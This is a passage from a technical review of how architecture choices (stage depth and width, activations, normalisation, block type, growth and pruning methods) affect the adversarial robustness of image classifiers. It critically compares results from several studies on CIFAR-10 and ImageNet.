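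Using coverage to guide test generation slightly increased the number of adversarial examples, by 4.56% according to Ren and colleagues' abstract or 3.35% according to their introduction. Coverage was better at measuring the diversity of a test set. It behaved as expected in 26 of 33 configurations when the variety of inputs changed, and in 30 of 33 when the class balance changed.

### What a designer can still use

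Coverage can help an engineer find gaps in a test set, especially one without labels. With labels, counting the images in each class is a simpler way to check balance. If a redesigned network has a new branch whose neurons never fire on the test images, a good score gives little information about that branch.

Coverage can also reveal unused neurons. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every image, as neuron 3 does on tests A and B, removing it doesn't change the predictions on those images. The engineer should also check attacked images before removing it, because a neuron that outputs zero on clean images may activate under attack. Counting active neurons can overstate how much of a layer the network uses, because two neurons that always activate together count twice. Effective rank avoids this by estimating the number of independent directions in the layer's outputs.

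Using coverage to choose between architectures would go well beyond its main uses. Guo and colleagues, who surveyed 89 studies of coverage-guided testing published up to April 2025, found that engineers mainly use coverage to generate tests, to select or prioritise them, and to judge whether they have tested enough. None of the experiments described above used it to choose an architecture. The survey focused on software testing, so it may have missed an example in the literature on network design. Guo and colleagues also list the relation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. The closest evidence for a designer remains Dong and colleagues' comparison of 14 architectures, in which higher neuron coverage was associated with slightly lower estimated robustness.

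## Comparing depth, width, activation and block type one at a time

An engineer can test whether one part of a network affects robustness by changing only that part, keeping the training and the attack the same, and checking whether robust accuracy rises. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups used this method to derive design rules for residual networks. They agreed on some rules, such as making the last stage small, but disagreed on others, such as which activation is best.

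### Weights and computation

A fair comparison also needs networks of similar size, because a larger network may be more robust whatever its design. Size can mean the number of weights or the amount of computation, and a redesign can hold one fixed while changing the other.

A 3-by-3 convolution with $c$ input and $c$ output channels has $9c^2$ weights and applies them at every position in its stage. In a WRN-34-10, a first-stage convolution has 160 channels and about 0.23 million weights, which it applies at $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ positions. A last-stage convolution has 640 channels and 3.7 million weights, but applies them at only 64 positions. The last-stage layer has 16 times as many weights, yet both layers need about 236 million multiplications per image. Removing one last-stage block frees enough weights for 16 first-stage blocks, but those 16 blocks need about 16 times as much computation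 as the block they replace.

### Shrinking the last stage

Huang, Wang and colleagues tested a grid of 125 depth settings for WRN-34-10. The standard network, with five blocks in every stage, ranked 45th for robustness. The top five all had one or three blocks in the last stage. The most robust network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and about half the weights of the standard network. It scored about 54% under 20-step PGD, compared with about 52% for the standard network. Some networks with more than 80 million weights were less robust than some with 20 million.

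The best of 125 networks leads partly by luck, but the same pattern appeared when Huang, Wang and colleagues changed one stage at a time. Removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy, but removing them from the last stage raised it. Narrowing had a similar effect. Cutting the last stage's widening factor from 10 to 4 gave a network with only 17 million weights that was about as robust as the one with 9, 7 and 1 blocks. Cutting the factor to 2 made the network less robust than it was at 4, and removing the last stage left it two points worse than the standard network.

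Huang, Wang and colleagues tried all 25 combinations of their top five depth settings and top five width settings, and none beat narrowing the last stage alone. They then multiplied all three widths of the narrowed network by the same factor. Increasing the number of weights 16-fold this way, from 4.3 million to 68 million, raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points, from 54.07% to 55.35%.

The largest version, WRN-34-R, has a similar number of weights to WRN-34-12. Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-R scored 0.9 points higher than WRN-34-12 after ordinary PGD training, 1.6 points higher after TRADES, which penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, and 1.3 points higher after MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images. Narrowing the last stage of other architectures brought smaller gains, such as 0.8 points for VGG-11 under AutoAttack and 0.7 for an ImageNet ResNet-50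 under ten-step PGD. The published results for a reshaped DenseNet and a reshaped DARTS network are identical to two decimal places under both AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack. This suggests a copying error, so these results add little evidence.

WRN-34-R also needs twice as much computation as WRN-34-12. Huang, Lu and colleagues retrained both networks with TRADES, along with a WRN-46-14 that needs about as much computation as WRN-34-R. Each score is an average over three seeds.

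| Network | Weights (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.6 | 51.97 |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 52.63 |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 | 19.1 | 53.23 |

WRN-34-R leads by 1.26 points when the networks have the same number of weights, but by only 0.60 when they use the same amount of computation. The smaller lead is still about five times the standard error across seeds, so the shape of the network probably matters, but about half of the 1.26-point lead may come from extra computation.

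### The Lipschitz explanation

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain their result as a trade-off. Adversarial training needs a large network to fit the attacked images, but a larger network can also amplify a perturbation more. They consider a network whose weights in layer $j$ are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_j$. If layer $j$ has $h_j$ units, the expected Lipschitz constant satisfies

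$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le \prod_{j=1}^{n} \big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j .$$

Each factor bounds how far a random weight matrix can stretch its input. With 100 units on both sides of a layer and $\sigma = 0.05$, the factor is $(10 + 10) \times 0.05 = 1$. With 400 units it is 2, so ten such layers multiply the bound by about a thousand. This assumes $\sigma$ stays the same as the layer widens, but common initialisation methods give wider layers smaller weights, which cancels the effect, at least at the start of training.

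The bound also implies that shrinking any stage should help, but only shrinking the last one did. Huang, Wang and colleagues therefore measured sensitivity directly. They attacked each test image with PGD, divided the change in the network's output by the largest change to any pixel, and averaged the results. Shrinking the last stage lowered the sensitivity of the whole network. Narrowing the first stage lowered sensitivity within that stage but not at the output. Narrowing the second stage lowered it at the output, but robust accuracy fell because clean accuracy fell too. The researchers suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't test it separately.

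### Dividing a budget between depth and width

Huang, Lu and colleagues ran larger grids on CIFAR-10, with 343 depth settings and 512 width settings. Neither total depth nor total width correlated strongly with robust accuracy, but their distribution between stages did matter. The most robust networks had on average twice as many blocks in each of the first two stages as in the last, and their widening factors across the three stages were in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1.

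They then held computation fixed and exchanged width for depth. If $D_i$ is the number of blocks in stage $i$ and $W_i$ its widening factor, the share of depth is

$$r_D = \frac{\sum D_i}{\sum D_i + \sum W_i}.$$

Robust accuracy rose until $r_D$ reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly. WRN-28-10 has four blocks and a widening factor of 10 in each of its three stages, so its $r_D$ is 12/(12 + 30), or 0.29. Huang, Lu and colleagues designed a network that uses the same amount of computation but has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3, so its $r_D$ is 35/(35 + 15), or 0.7. It was more robust than WRN-70-16, which needs eight times as much computation. The value 0.7 has no meaning outside this family of networks, because $r_D$ adds numbers of blocks to widening factors, which are multiples of 16, 32 or 64 channels.

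*RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested more than 150 networks on ImageNet, most with about 26 million weights, as in ResNet-50. To save time, they were trained with Fast-AT, a form of adversarial training with a single FGSM step, and their robust accuracy was measured under ten steps of PGD at 4/255. Changing the blocks per stage from ResNet-50's 3-4-6-3 to 5-8-13-1 raised robust accuracy from 30.43% to 33.33% and clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

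The two designs have almost the same number of weights. Cutting two blocks from ResNet-50's last stage removes 8.9 million weights, while the seven blocks added to the third stage have 7.8 million and the six added across the first two stages have 1.3 million. But every block needs about the same amount of computation, so going from 16 blocks to 27 increases the network's computation by more than half. Some of the gain may come from this extra computation, as with WRN-34-R.

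Peng and colleagues recommend making a network deeper and narrower until catastrophic overfitting begins. That limit depends partly on Fast-AT's single-step attack. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained with ten PGD steps and also found that too much depth hurts, so depth probably has a limit under either attack. An engineer who trains with PGD should still look for that limit again.

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, turned these findings into a rule for any number of stages. For a network with $n$ stages, with $D_i$ blocks in stage $i$ and $W_i$ channels in each of its 3-by-3 convolutions, they define

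$$\text{width-to-depth ratio} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}.$$

Peng and colleagues calculate a network's width-to-depth ratio by dividing the number of channels in each stage by the number of blocks, then averaging the results. They leave out the last stage because shrinking it improves robustness anyway. ResNet-50 has 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks in its first three stages, so the stage ratios are 21.3, 32 and 42.7, with an average of 32. They trained random networks with three to six stages and found that the most robust tenth had average ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. Their redesigned ResNet-50 has 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in its four stages and 36, 72 and 140 channels in the first three, which gives an average of 9.0.

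Whether a network meets this rule can depend on how its channels are counted. For the 3-by-3 convolutions in the first three stages of the largest ImageNet network, *RobArch* lists 128, 256 and 504 channels, divided into two groups, while *Robust Principles* lists 64, 128 and 252. The ratios for the redesigned ImageNet networks therefore seem to count only one group. Counting both would double the redesigned ResNet-50's ratio to 18, which is still well below 32 but outside the recommended range.

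The final ImageNet networks in the two papers also have the same sizes and identical AutoAttack scores, so *Robust Principles* does not independently confirm *RobArch* on ImageNet. The agreement between *RobArch* and the two CIFAR-10 studies is better evidence, since it spans different groups, datasets and training methods. All three found that a small last stage helps. For the earlier stages, Huang, Lu and colleagues recommend equal numbers of blocks, while *RobArch* recommends increasing the number from one stage to the next.

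### Smooth activations

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, which affects the gradients that adversarial training uses to attack images and to update weights. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) suspected that the jump harms both steps. They tested this with $\frac{1}{10}\log(1+e^{10x})$, a curve close to ReLU whose slope rises gradually, from 0.27 at $x = -0.1$ to 0.73 at $x = 0.1$.

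They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet against a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255 and tested it with 200 steps of PGD. In the first experiments, the network computed its outputs with ReLU and used the slope of a smooth function only to calculate gradients.

| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean (%) | PGD, 200 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Attacking the images | 68.3 | 34.5 |
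| Updating the weights | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Using the smooth curve for the outputs as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. The best activation was SiLU, which multiplies its input by a smooth step from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised the network's robust accuracy by 9.3 points to 42.3% and its clean accuracy by 0.9 points. In the table, better gradients alone account for 3.9 points of the robust accuracy gain. The rest could come from SiLU's different shape or its greater smoothness, which this comparison does not separate.

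More training effort did not produce the same gain. A second attack step raised the ReLU network's score by 0.6 points, and training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8. Gradient masking is also unlikely to explain the gain. A smooth activation gives the attacker better gradients, so the attack is more likely to be too weak on the ReLU network.

### Activations and weight decay

On CIFAR-10 the advantage is much less consistent. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tried different activations in a ResNet-18 and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD. The smooth Softplus scored 54.30%, compared with 53.58% for ReLU, but GELU, which has a shape similar to SiLU, scored 52.21%.

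They also found that these scores depend on weight decay, the setting that keeps weights small. A small change in it could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, a larger effect than most architectural changes have. Published papers used values from 0.0001 to 0.0005, often for the same architecture. Some activations, such as ELU and tanh, did so badly at 0.0005 that Pang and colleagues used a tenth of that value for them.

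Huang, Lu and colleagues therefore chose the best of three weight-decay values for each activation before comparing them. They also found that smooth activations work well only if weight decay is not applied to the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation. Batch normalisation standardises the values in each channel, then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. With these adjustments, ReLU still did better than the smooth activations in most cases across three datasets and many network sizes. SiLU did best only under a longer training recipe, with 400 passes through the data and averaged weights.

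SiLU is probably sensitive because its shape, unlike ReLU's, depends on the scale of its inputs. For inputs of 3 and −3, it returns 2.86 and −0.14, much like ReLU. For 0.1 and −0.1, it returns 0.052 and −0.048, which is close to halving the input. If weight decay shrinks the learned scale and the inputs become small, SiLU becomes nearly linear, and a network with only linear activations can represent very little.

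In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues reply that leaving these parameters out of weight decay is the correct implementation, and they recommend SiLU for all datasets. When they changed only the activation, on ImageNet, SiLU added 3.5 points and GELU 2.5. On CIFAR they report SiLU only together with their other changes, so those results can't settle the disagreement. The same is true of the high scores in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), which come from combining SiLU, larger networks and averaged weights.

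The evidence for SiLU is therefore good on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, an engineer should tune weight decay separately for ReLU and SiLU, using the same training recipe as the final network. Versions of SiLU with learned parameters scored slightly below plain SiLU on ImageNet, so they are not worth using there.

Peng and colleagues found that removing activations from ResNet-50 blocks lowered robust accuracy. With all three activations in each block, robust accuracy was about 30.5%. Averaged over the possible positions, it fell to 29.0% with one activation removed and 24.8% with two removed. By contrast, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, keeps only one activation per block, which improves its clean accuracy.

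### Normalisation

Batch normalisation computes the mean and spread of each channel over a batch of images. Instance normalisation computes them for each image separately, and group normalisation computes them for each image over several channels at once. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained the same network with each method and tested it with AutoAttack.

| Normalisation | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
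|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 51.43 | 25.35 | 16.25 |
| Group | 51.23 | 25.09 | 13.01 |
| Instance | 49.34 | 22.68 | 8.18 |

Batch and group normalisation are practically tied on the two CIFAR datasets, but batch normalisation is clearly ahead on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. Much of that lead comes from better classification in general, since its clean accuracy is also 11 points higher. In *RobArch*, instance normalisation barely trained on full ImageNet and reached only 8.5% accuracy under PGD.

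An earlier paper, *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), came to the opposite conclusion. In one test on 100 altered images of handwritten digits, networks trained with batch normalisation scored 74%, while those trained with weight decay instead scored 86%. The paper deliberately avoided adversarial training, and 100 images leave a large sampling error. Batch normalisation may well hurt a network with standard training, but that is little reason to remove it from a network that will be trained adversarially.

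Leaving out one of the three normalisation steps in each ResNet-50 block may help slightly. In *RobArch*, removing the first step raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points, while removing the last lowered it by 0.8. In the otherwise finished design, removing the first added 0.4 points, about as much as results vary by chance.

While adversarial training generates an attack, batch normalisation can use either the current batch's statistics or stored averages. When Pang and colleagues compared the two on six architectures, stored averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction. A fair comparison of clean accuracy between designs therefore requires the same option for all of them.

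### The stem

The stem is the first part of a network, which reduces a large image to a manageable resolution. In ResNet-50, it is a 7-by-7 convolution that halves the resolution, followed by max-pooling, which halves it again by keeping the largest value in each neighbourhood. Many transformers instead cut the image into separate square patches and apply the same filters to each.

*Robust Principles* compared several stems on ResNet-50, again training with Fast-AT and attacking with ten-step PGD at 4/255. The original stem scored 30.59%, and one with non-overlapping 4-by-4 patches scored 31.68%. Increasing the overlap between patches raised this steadily to 33.20%. Keeping the 7-by-7 convolution but moving the second halving of resolution into the first residual block gave 33.08%. Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels added 1.5 points with only about 10,000 extra weights. In related experiments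 in *RobArch*, stems with 3-by-3 or 5-by-5 filters led to catastrophic overfitting, another result that may not carry over to PGD training.

### Block type

The basic residual block has two 3-by-3 convolutions. A bottleneck block has a single 3-by-3 convolution between two 1-by-1 convolutions, which reduce the number of channels and then restore it. An inverted bottleneck increases the number of channels in the middle instead. Huang, Lu and colleagues compared all three on CIFAR-10 at several sizes. The basic block did best in small networks and the bottleneck in large ones, while the inverted bottleneck never did best. *RobArch* also found that inverted bottlenecks harm robustness on ImageNet. The order of layers also matters, especially in the basic block, which became substantially more robust with the activation before each convolution instead of after it.

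Huang, Lu and colleagues then improved the bottleneck in a very large network with about 265 million weights. They first split the 3-by-3 convolution into parallel groups, then fed the output of each part into the next, and finally added a modified squeeze-and-excitation unit. Such a unit averages each channel over the image, passes the averages through a small network and uses the result to strengthen or weaken each channel.

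| Block | CIFAR-10, PGD 20 steps (%) | CIFAR-100, PGD 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 56.78 | 29.76 |
| Bottleneck | 57.49 | 32.08 |
| With parallel groups | 57.50 | 31.63 |
| With chained groups | 59.48 | 33.46 |
| With modified squeeze-and-excitation | 60.48 | 33.88 |

This comparison is well controlled, since all five networks have nearly the same number of weights and the same computation. The chained groups brought the largest gain on CIFAR-10, about two points. Parallel groups alone made no difference there and did slightly worse on CIFAR-100.

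Results for the ordinary squeeze-and-excitation unit differ between studies. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that it lowered PGD accuracy by 0.6 points, and suspected that it suppressed or amplified some channels too much. When they added a shortcut around it, the unit instead raised accuracy by 0.4 points. However, *Robust Principles* reports a gain of 2.1 points from the ordinary unit on ImageNet.

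Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the reduction ratio $r$, which sets how narrow the small network inside the unit is. With 256 channels, its middle layer has 16 neurons when $r = 16$ and 64 when $r = 4$. Huang, Lu and colleagues had used 16. But when Peng and colleagues varied $r$ in a WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 16 gave a gain of 0.5 points under AutoAttack, compared with 0.8 for a ratio of 2 or 4, and only ratios of 32 and above lowered accuracy. The ratio therefore can't fully explain the disagreement. The two networks also differed in block type and size (27 million and 265 million weights), and either difference could matter.

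A fair comparison of filter sizes has to keep the size of the network fixed. In *RobArch*, enlarging ResNet-50's filters from 3-by-3 to 7-by-7 raised robust accuracy by 4.2 points but also tripled the number of weights. When Peng and colleagues gave three versions of a later design the same 46 million weights, the deeper one scored 42.06%, the wider one 41.43% and the one with 5-by-5 filters 41.00%. Huang, Lu and colleagues tried 64 combinations of filter sizes on small images and also recommend 3-by-3 filters.

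### Adding the changes together

Changes that each help on their own may help less, or even hurt, when combined. *RobArch* (Peng et al.) found three width settings that improved ResNet-50 by 0.8, 1.7 and 1.6 points. Combining them gained only 0.6 points, rather than the roughly 4 expected if their effects were independent. Replacing ReLU with SiLU inside the squeeze-and-excitation unit helped at first, but made the network 1.2 points worse once the rest of the block used SiLU.

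Peng and colleagues added changes one at a time and kept only those that still helped. *Robust Principles* gives the steps for ResNet-50, with each design trained three times. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 rose from 30.59% to 39.65%. The new depths and widths added 3.3 points, the stem changes 1.0, squeeze-and-excitation 1.5 and SiLU 3.2. The two stem changes had added 2.5 and 1.5 points on their own, but together they added only 1.0 after the change in depth. Each measured gain depends on the changes made before it, so a different order would give different gains and might lead to a different design.

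The gain also depends on the training method. The table shows by how many percentage points two redesigned networks beat WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The network from Huang, Lu and colleagues uses about as much computation as WRN-28-10, and the one from *Robust Principles* has about as many weights.

| Training | Huang, Lu and colleagues, PGD 20 steps | *Robust Principles*, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 5.2 | 3.5 |
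| TRADES | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| MART | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Both networks gain most under ordinary PGD training. An engineer who chose an architecture using PGD results and then trained the final version with TRADES could lose much of the expected benefit.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer uses attention instead of convolutions to combine information from all the patches of an image. Some early studies suggested that this made transformers more robust, but in many of them the networks being compared also differed in size, activation and training.

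*RobArch* reports results from Bai and colleagues (2021), who compared a transformer with a convolutional network of similar size and gave the convolutional network GELU, the activation transformers commonly use. Under AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255, the transformer DeiT-S (22 million weights) had 35.50% accuracy and ResNet-50 (26 million) had 35.51%. Their clean accuracies were also within one percentage point.

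Training a transformer and a convolutional network with the same recipe does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the recipe can suit one much better than the other. With Fast-AT, ResNet-50 scored 30.4% under ten-step PGD, the transformer Swin-T scored 18.5%, and ConvNeXt-T, which is convolutional, scored only 10.5%, so Swin-T's low score does not show that transformers are less robust. Peng and colleagues point out that designers usually train Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T with the AdamW optimiser, very small training steps and heavy changes to the training images, none of which Fast-AT uses. With a more suitable recipe, ConvNeXt-T reached 41.6% under the stronger AutoAttack. But AdamW can also reduce robustness. When Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with AdamW instead of ordinary gradient descent with momentum, its AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.5% to 42.4%.

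A better approach is to train each architecture with a recipe that suits it and compare networks of equal size. *RobArch* does this on ImageNet with XCiT, a family of transformers that led the RobustBench leaderboard at the time, and takes the XCiT scores from the published work on those networks.

| Weights (millions) | XCiT clean (%) | RobArch clean (%) | XCiT AutoAttack (%) | RobArch AutoAttack (%) |
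|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 72.34 | 70.17 | 41.78 | 44.14 |
| 46 | 74.04 | 71.88 | 45.24 | 46.26 |
| 104 | 73.76 | 73.44 | 47.60 | 48.94 |

The convolutional networks lead by 1 to 2.5 points under attack, and the transformers lead on clean images. Peng and colleagues had tuned their architecture for robustness over more than 150 training runs, so its lead doesn't show that convolution is better in general. An unmodified ResNet-50 scored 34.96%, well below the XCiT network of the same size.

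Some later comparisons still involve models that were trained differently. On CIFAR-10, *Robust Principles* compares a redesigned WRN-34-12, with 65.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, to the transformer Swin-B, with 47.5%. The WRN had trained on a million additional generated images. Without them, and with ordinary PGD training, the same architecture scored 51.8%, so about 14 of the 18 points came from the training. ViT-B/16, a transformer about the same size as Swin-B, scored 50.0%, less than two points below the WRN's 51.8%.

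## Measuring each layer to decide where to add or remove capacity

An engineer can also measure each layer of a trained network and use the scores to choose which layer to widen, shrink or modify. If the scores identify the right layers, this avoids many of the training runs needed to compare changes one at a time. To check this, the engineer has to make the same amount of change at random places, or spread it evenly across all layers, and compare the robust accuracies.

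### Effective rank

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE*, measure how many independent directions a block's outputs use when the network is under attack. They attack a batch of images with PGD, average each of the block's output channels over all positions, and put the results in a table with one row per image and one column per channel. They then subtract each column's mean and compute the table's singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how far the images spread along each independent direction. The effective rank is

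$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Suppose a table has three non-zero singular values. If they are equal, each $p_i$ is 1/3 and $r$ is 3. If they are 6, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ is 0.736, and $r$ is about 2.1. The images still vary in three directions, but mostly in one.

### How GRAPE grows a network

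GRAPE, short for guided parameter-space evolution, starts from a narrow ResNet-18. Each of the eight residual blocks has two convolutions, and the number of channels between them is the block's hidden width, $d$. Changing $d$ doesn't affect the number of channels that leave the block, so the shortcut still fits. Every block starts at a quarter of its standard hidden width, which means 16 channels in the first blocks and 128 in the last. Training then repeats four steps:

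1. Train the network adversarially for a fixed number of passes through the data.
2. Compute the effective rank $r$ of each block's output on attacked images, with the shortcut included.
3. Divide $r$ by the block's hidden width to get its score, $u = r/d$.
4. Widen the block with the highest score by a factor of $4^{1/10}$, or about 15%.

A block reaches its standard width after ten widenings and may grow beyond it. Suppose one block has an effective rank of 12 and a hidden width of 16, giving a score of 0.75, and another has an effective rank of 40 and a hidden width of 128, giving a score of 0.31. The first block has the higher score, so it grows to 18 channels. If its effective rank stays at 12, its score falls to 0.67.

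The new channels get random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so adding them does not change the block's output. The outgoing weights still have a gradient, so the next training step moves them away from zero and the new channels begin to contribute.

The score may favour early blocks for reasons unrelated to attacks. With a batch of 128 images, the centred table has at most 127 non-zero singular values, so a last-stage block that starts with 128 hidden channels can't score above 1. A first-stage block with 64 output channels and 16 hidden ones can score up to 4. The effective rank also includes what the shortcut adds, while the denominator counts only the channels inside the block. Ye and colleagues did not test the score on clean images, so they did not show whether the attack affects the choice.

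### What the score adds

Ye and colleagues tested GRAPE on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They also used stabilised training on some of the networks. This method shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, trains the network to keep its loss low there too, and puts more emphasis on the most vulnerable images. In the table, "fixed order" means the blocks grew one after another, from first to last, until the network was a standard ResNet-18. Computation and weights are relative to the fixed network.

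| Training | Computation | Weights | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.74 | 51.70 |
| Growth guided by the score | 0.996 | 0.748 | 82.82 | 53.28 |
| Fixed network, stabilised | 1.000 | 1.000 | 81.71 | 56.05 |
| Growth in fixed order, stabilised | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.51 | 56.52 |
| Growth guided by the score, stabilised (GRAPE) | 1.009 | 0.786 | 82.43 | 56.94 |

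GRAPE beats the fixed network by 5.24 points, but stabilised training alone accounts for 4.35 of them. Growing the network in a fixed order adds 0.47, and using the score to choose the block adds the remaining 0.42. If two of these networks disagree on 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, a lead of 0.42 points is only 1.3 standard errors. Differences between random seeds would add further uncertainty, which can't be estimated because Ye and colleagues give only one figure per method.

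Without stabilisation, guided growth gained 1.58 points over the fixed network. Either the growth or the score could be responsible, because no run without stabilisation grew a network in a fixed order. Ye and colleagues also cite the 56.52% as evidence that gradual growth helps even when the final architecture is the same, but they compare it with the 51.70% of the fixed network without stabilisation. The gain over the stabilised fixed network is 0.47 points.

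The 51.70% is the fixed network's best result on the test images. Choosing the best result biases the figure upwards, and if the other figures were chosen the same way, differences of half a point mean even less. Ye and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which they list as a limitation of the study.

The score may reduce the network's size more than it improves robustness, since GRAPE's final network has 21% fewer weights than ResNet-18 for about the same computation. Widening a block by a given percentage adds roughly the same computation in every stage but far fewer weights in the early ones, so GRAPE must have shifted width towards the early blocks. The hand-designed networks similarly ended up with a small last stage. Training GRAPE's final shape from scratch and comparing it with a ResNet-18 with a narrowed last stage would show whether an engineer needs the score to find such a shape.

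### Neuron sensitivity

Other measurements score single channels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, treat each channel as a neuron and measure how much an attack changes its output. For $N$ images $x_i$ with attacked copies $x_i'$, the sensitivity of neuron $n$ is

$$\sigma(n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\|n(x_i) - n(x_i')\|_1}{\dim n(x_i)},$$

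the average absolute change per position. If a channel's outputs at four positions are 1, 0, 2 and 1 on the clean image and 1.5, 0, 1 and 1.5 on the attacked one, its sensitivity for that image is 2/4, or 0.5.

Slightly weakening a network's most sensitive channels can make it more robust, but weakening them too much can ruin its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a VGG-16 with standard training by multiplying the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of channels by a factor below 1. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen less sensitive channels. At a factor of 0.95, the two networks had similar clean accuracy, and the one with weakened sensitive channels was more robust. At about 0.7, that network could no longer classify even clean images, while the other still worked. The sensitive channels evidently carry much of the information the network needs,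 so removing them is a poor way to make it robust.

Zhang and colleagues therefore kept these channels and made their outputs steadier. They trained the network adversarially, with an added penalty for any difference between the outputs of sensitive channels in the last six convolutional layers on clean and attacked images. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. NAttack is an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients.

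| Channels under the penalty | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | NAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 37.4 | 42.6 |
| Random 10% | 83.5 | 35.5 | 43.3 |
| All | 85.2 | 37.9 | 43.4 |
| Most sensitive 10% | 86.0 | 39.6 | 44.5 |

Here, choosing channels by measurement beat choosing them at random by 4.1 points under PGD and 1.2 under NAttack. Part of the 4.1-point gap arises because penalizing random channels left the network 1.9 points below ordinary adversarial training. The comparison also changes the strength of the penalty, not just its location. The penalty sums the differences over all the channels it covers, so with the same weighting it is stronger on sensitive channels than on random ones, and strongest when it covers every channel. Tuning the weighting for each row would separate the two effects.

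Every row used the same architecture. Zhang and colleagues do draw one conclusion about architecture, that ReLU amplifies the effect of an attack, but their measurement is not a good reason to replace ReLU. They divide the change in each channel by the size of its clean output, and in one layer of the standard network this ratio rises from 1.54 before ReLU to 20.59 after it. ReLU can't move two values further apart, so it can raise the ratio only by shrinking the clean output in the denominator, for example by setting negative values to zero.

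### Pruning different layers by different amounts

Pruning removes weights from a network, usually after adversarial training, and then trains the remaining ones further. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, which saves time only on suitable hardware. Structured pruning removes whole filters, which leaves a smaller architecture. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 pruning methods designed to preserve robustness and found that few of the papers proposing them included a comparison with a simple rule, such as removing the smallest weights.

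Piras and colleagues tried two versions of that rule on CIFAR-10. The first removed the same share of weights from every layer. The second used LAMP, which sets each layer's share based on the sizes of its weights, without running an attack. The table gives the percentage accuracy under AutoAttack after each version removed 90%, 95% or 99% of the weights.

| Network and version | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
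|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, equal shares | 39.69 | 37.57 | 30.04 |
| ResNet-18, LAMP | 42.19 | 39.94 | 36.98 |
| VGG16, equal shares | 35.54 | 32.47 | 27.52 |
| VGG16, LAMP | 40.12 | 37.81 | 33.07 |

Treating layers differently, without measuring robustness, added 2.4 to 6.9 points. On both networks, with 99% of the weights removed, the LAMP version beat five of the ten specialised methods that Piras and colleagues re-tested.

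Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, let gradient descent choose the shares under attack. In their method, HARP, each layer has an adjustable number that sets the share of weights it keeps, and each weight has an adjustable importance score. Training changes both to lower the loss on attacked images plus a penalty on size,

$$\max\Big\{\frac{\text{weights kept}}{\text{target number}} - 1,\; 0\Big\}.$$

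If the target is 10,000 weights and the network keeps 15,000, the penalty is 0.5. Once the network meets the target, the penalty is zero and no longer pushes it to shrink. Each layer must keep at least a tenth of the overall target share, so pruning can't remove a layer.

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested each half of the method alone, removing 99% of the weights and attacking with ten steps of PGD. With learned importance scores and equal shares, VGG16 scored 39.80% and ResNet-18 43.69%. Learning the shares as well raised these to 48.71% and 50.36%. Learning only the shares gave 46.74% and 46.64%, so at 99%, how much they removed from each layer mattered more than which weights they removed. At 99.9%, the order reversed, and VGG16 scored 28.02% with learned shares alone and 34.03% with learned importance scores alone. The published ResNet-18 figures for TRADES and MART are identical at 99%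 and 99.9%, probably because of a copying error, so only the results for ordinary PGD training are used here.

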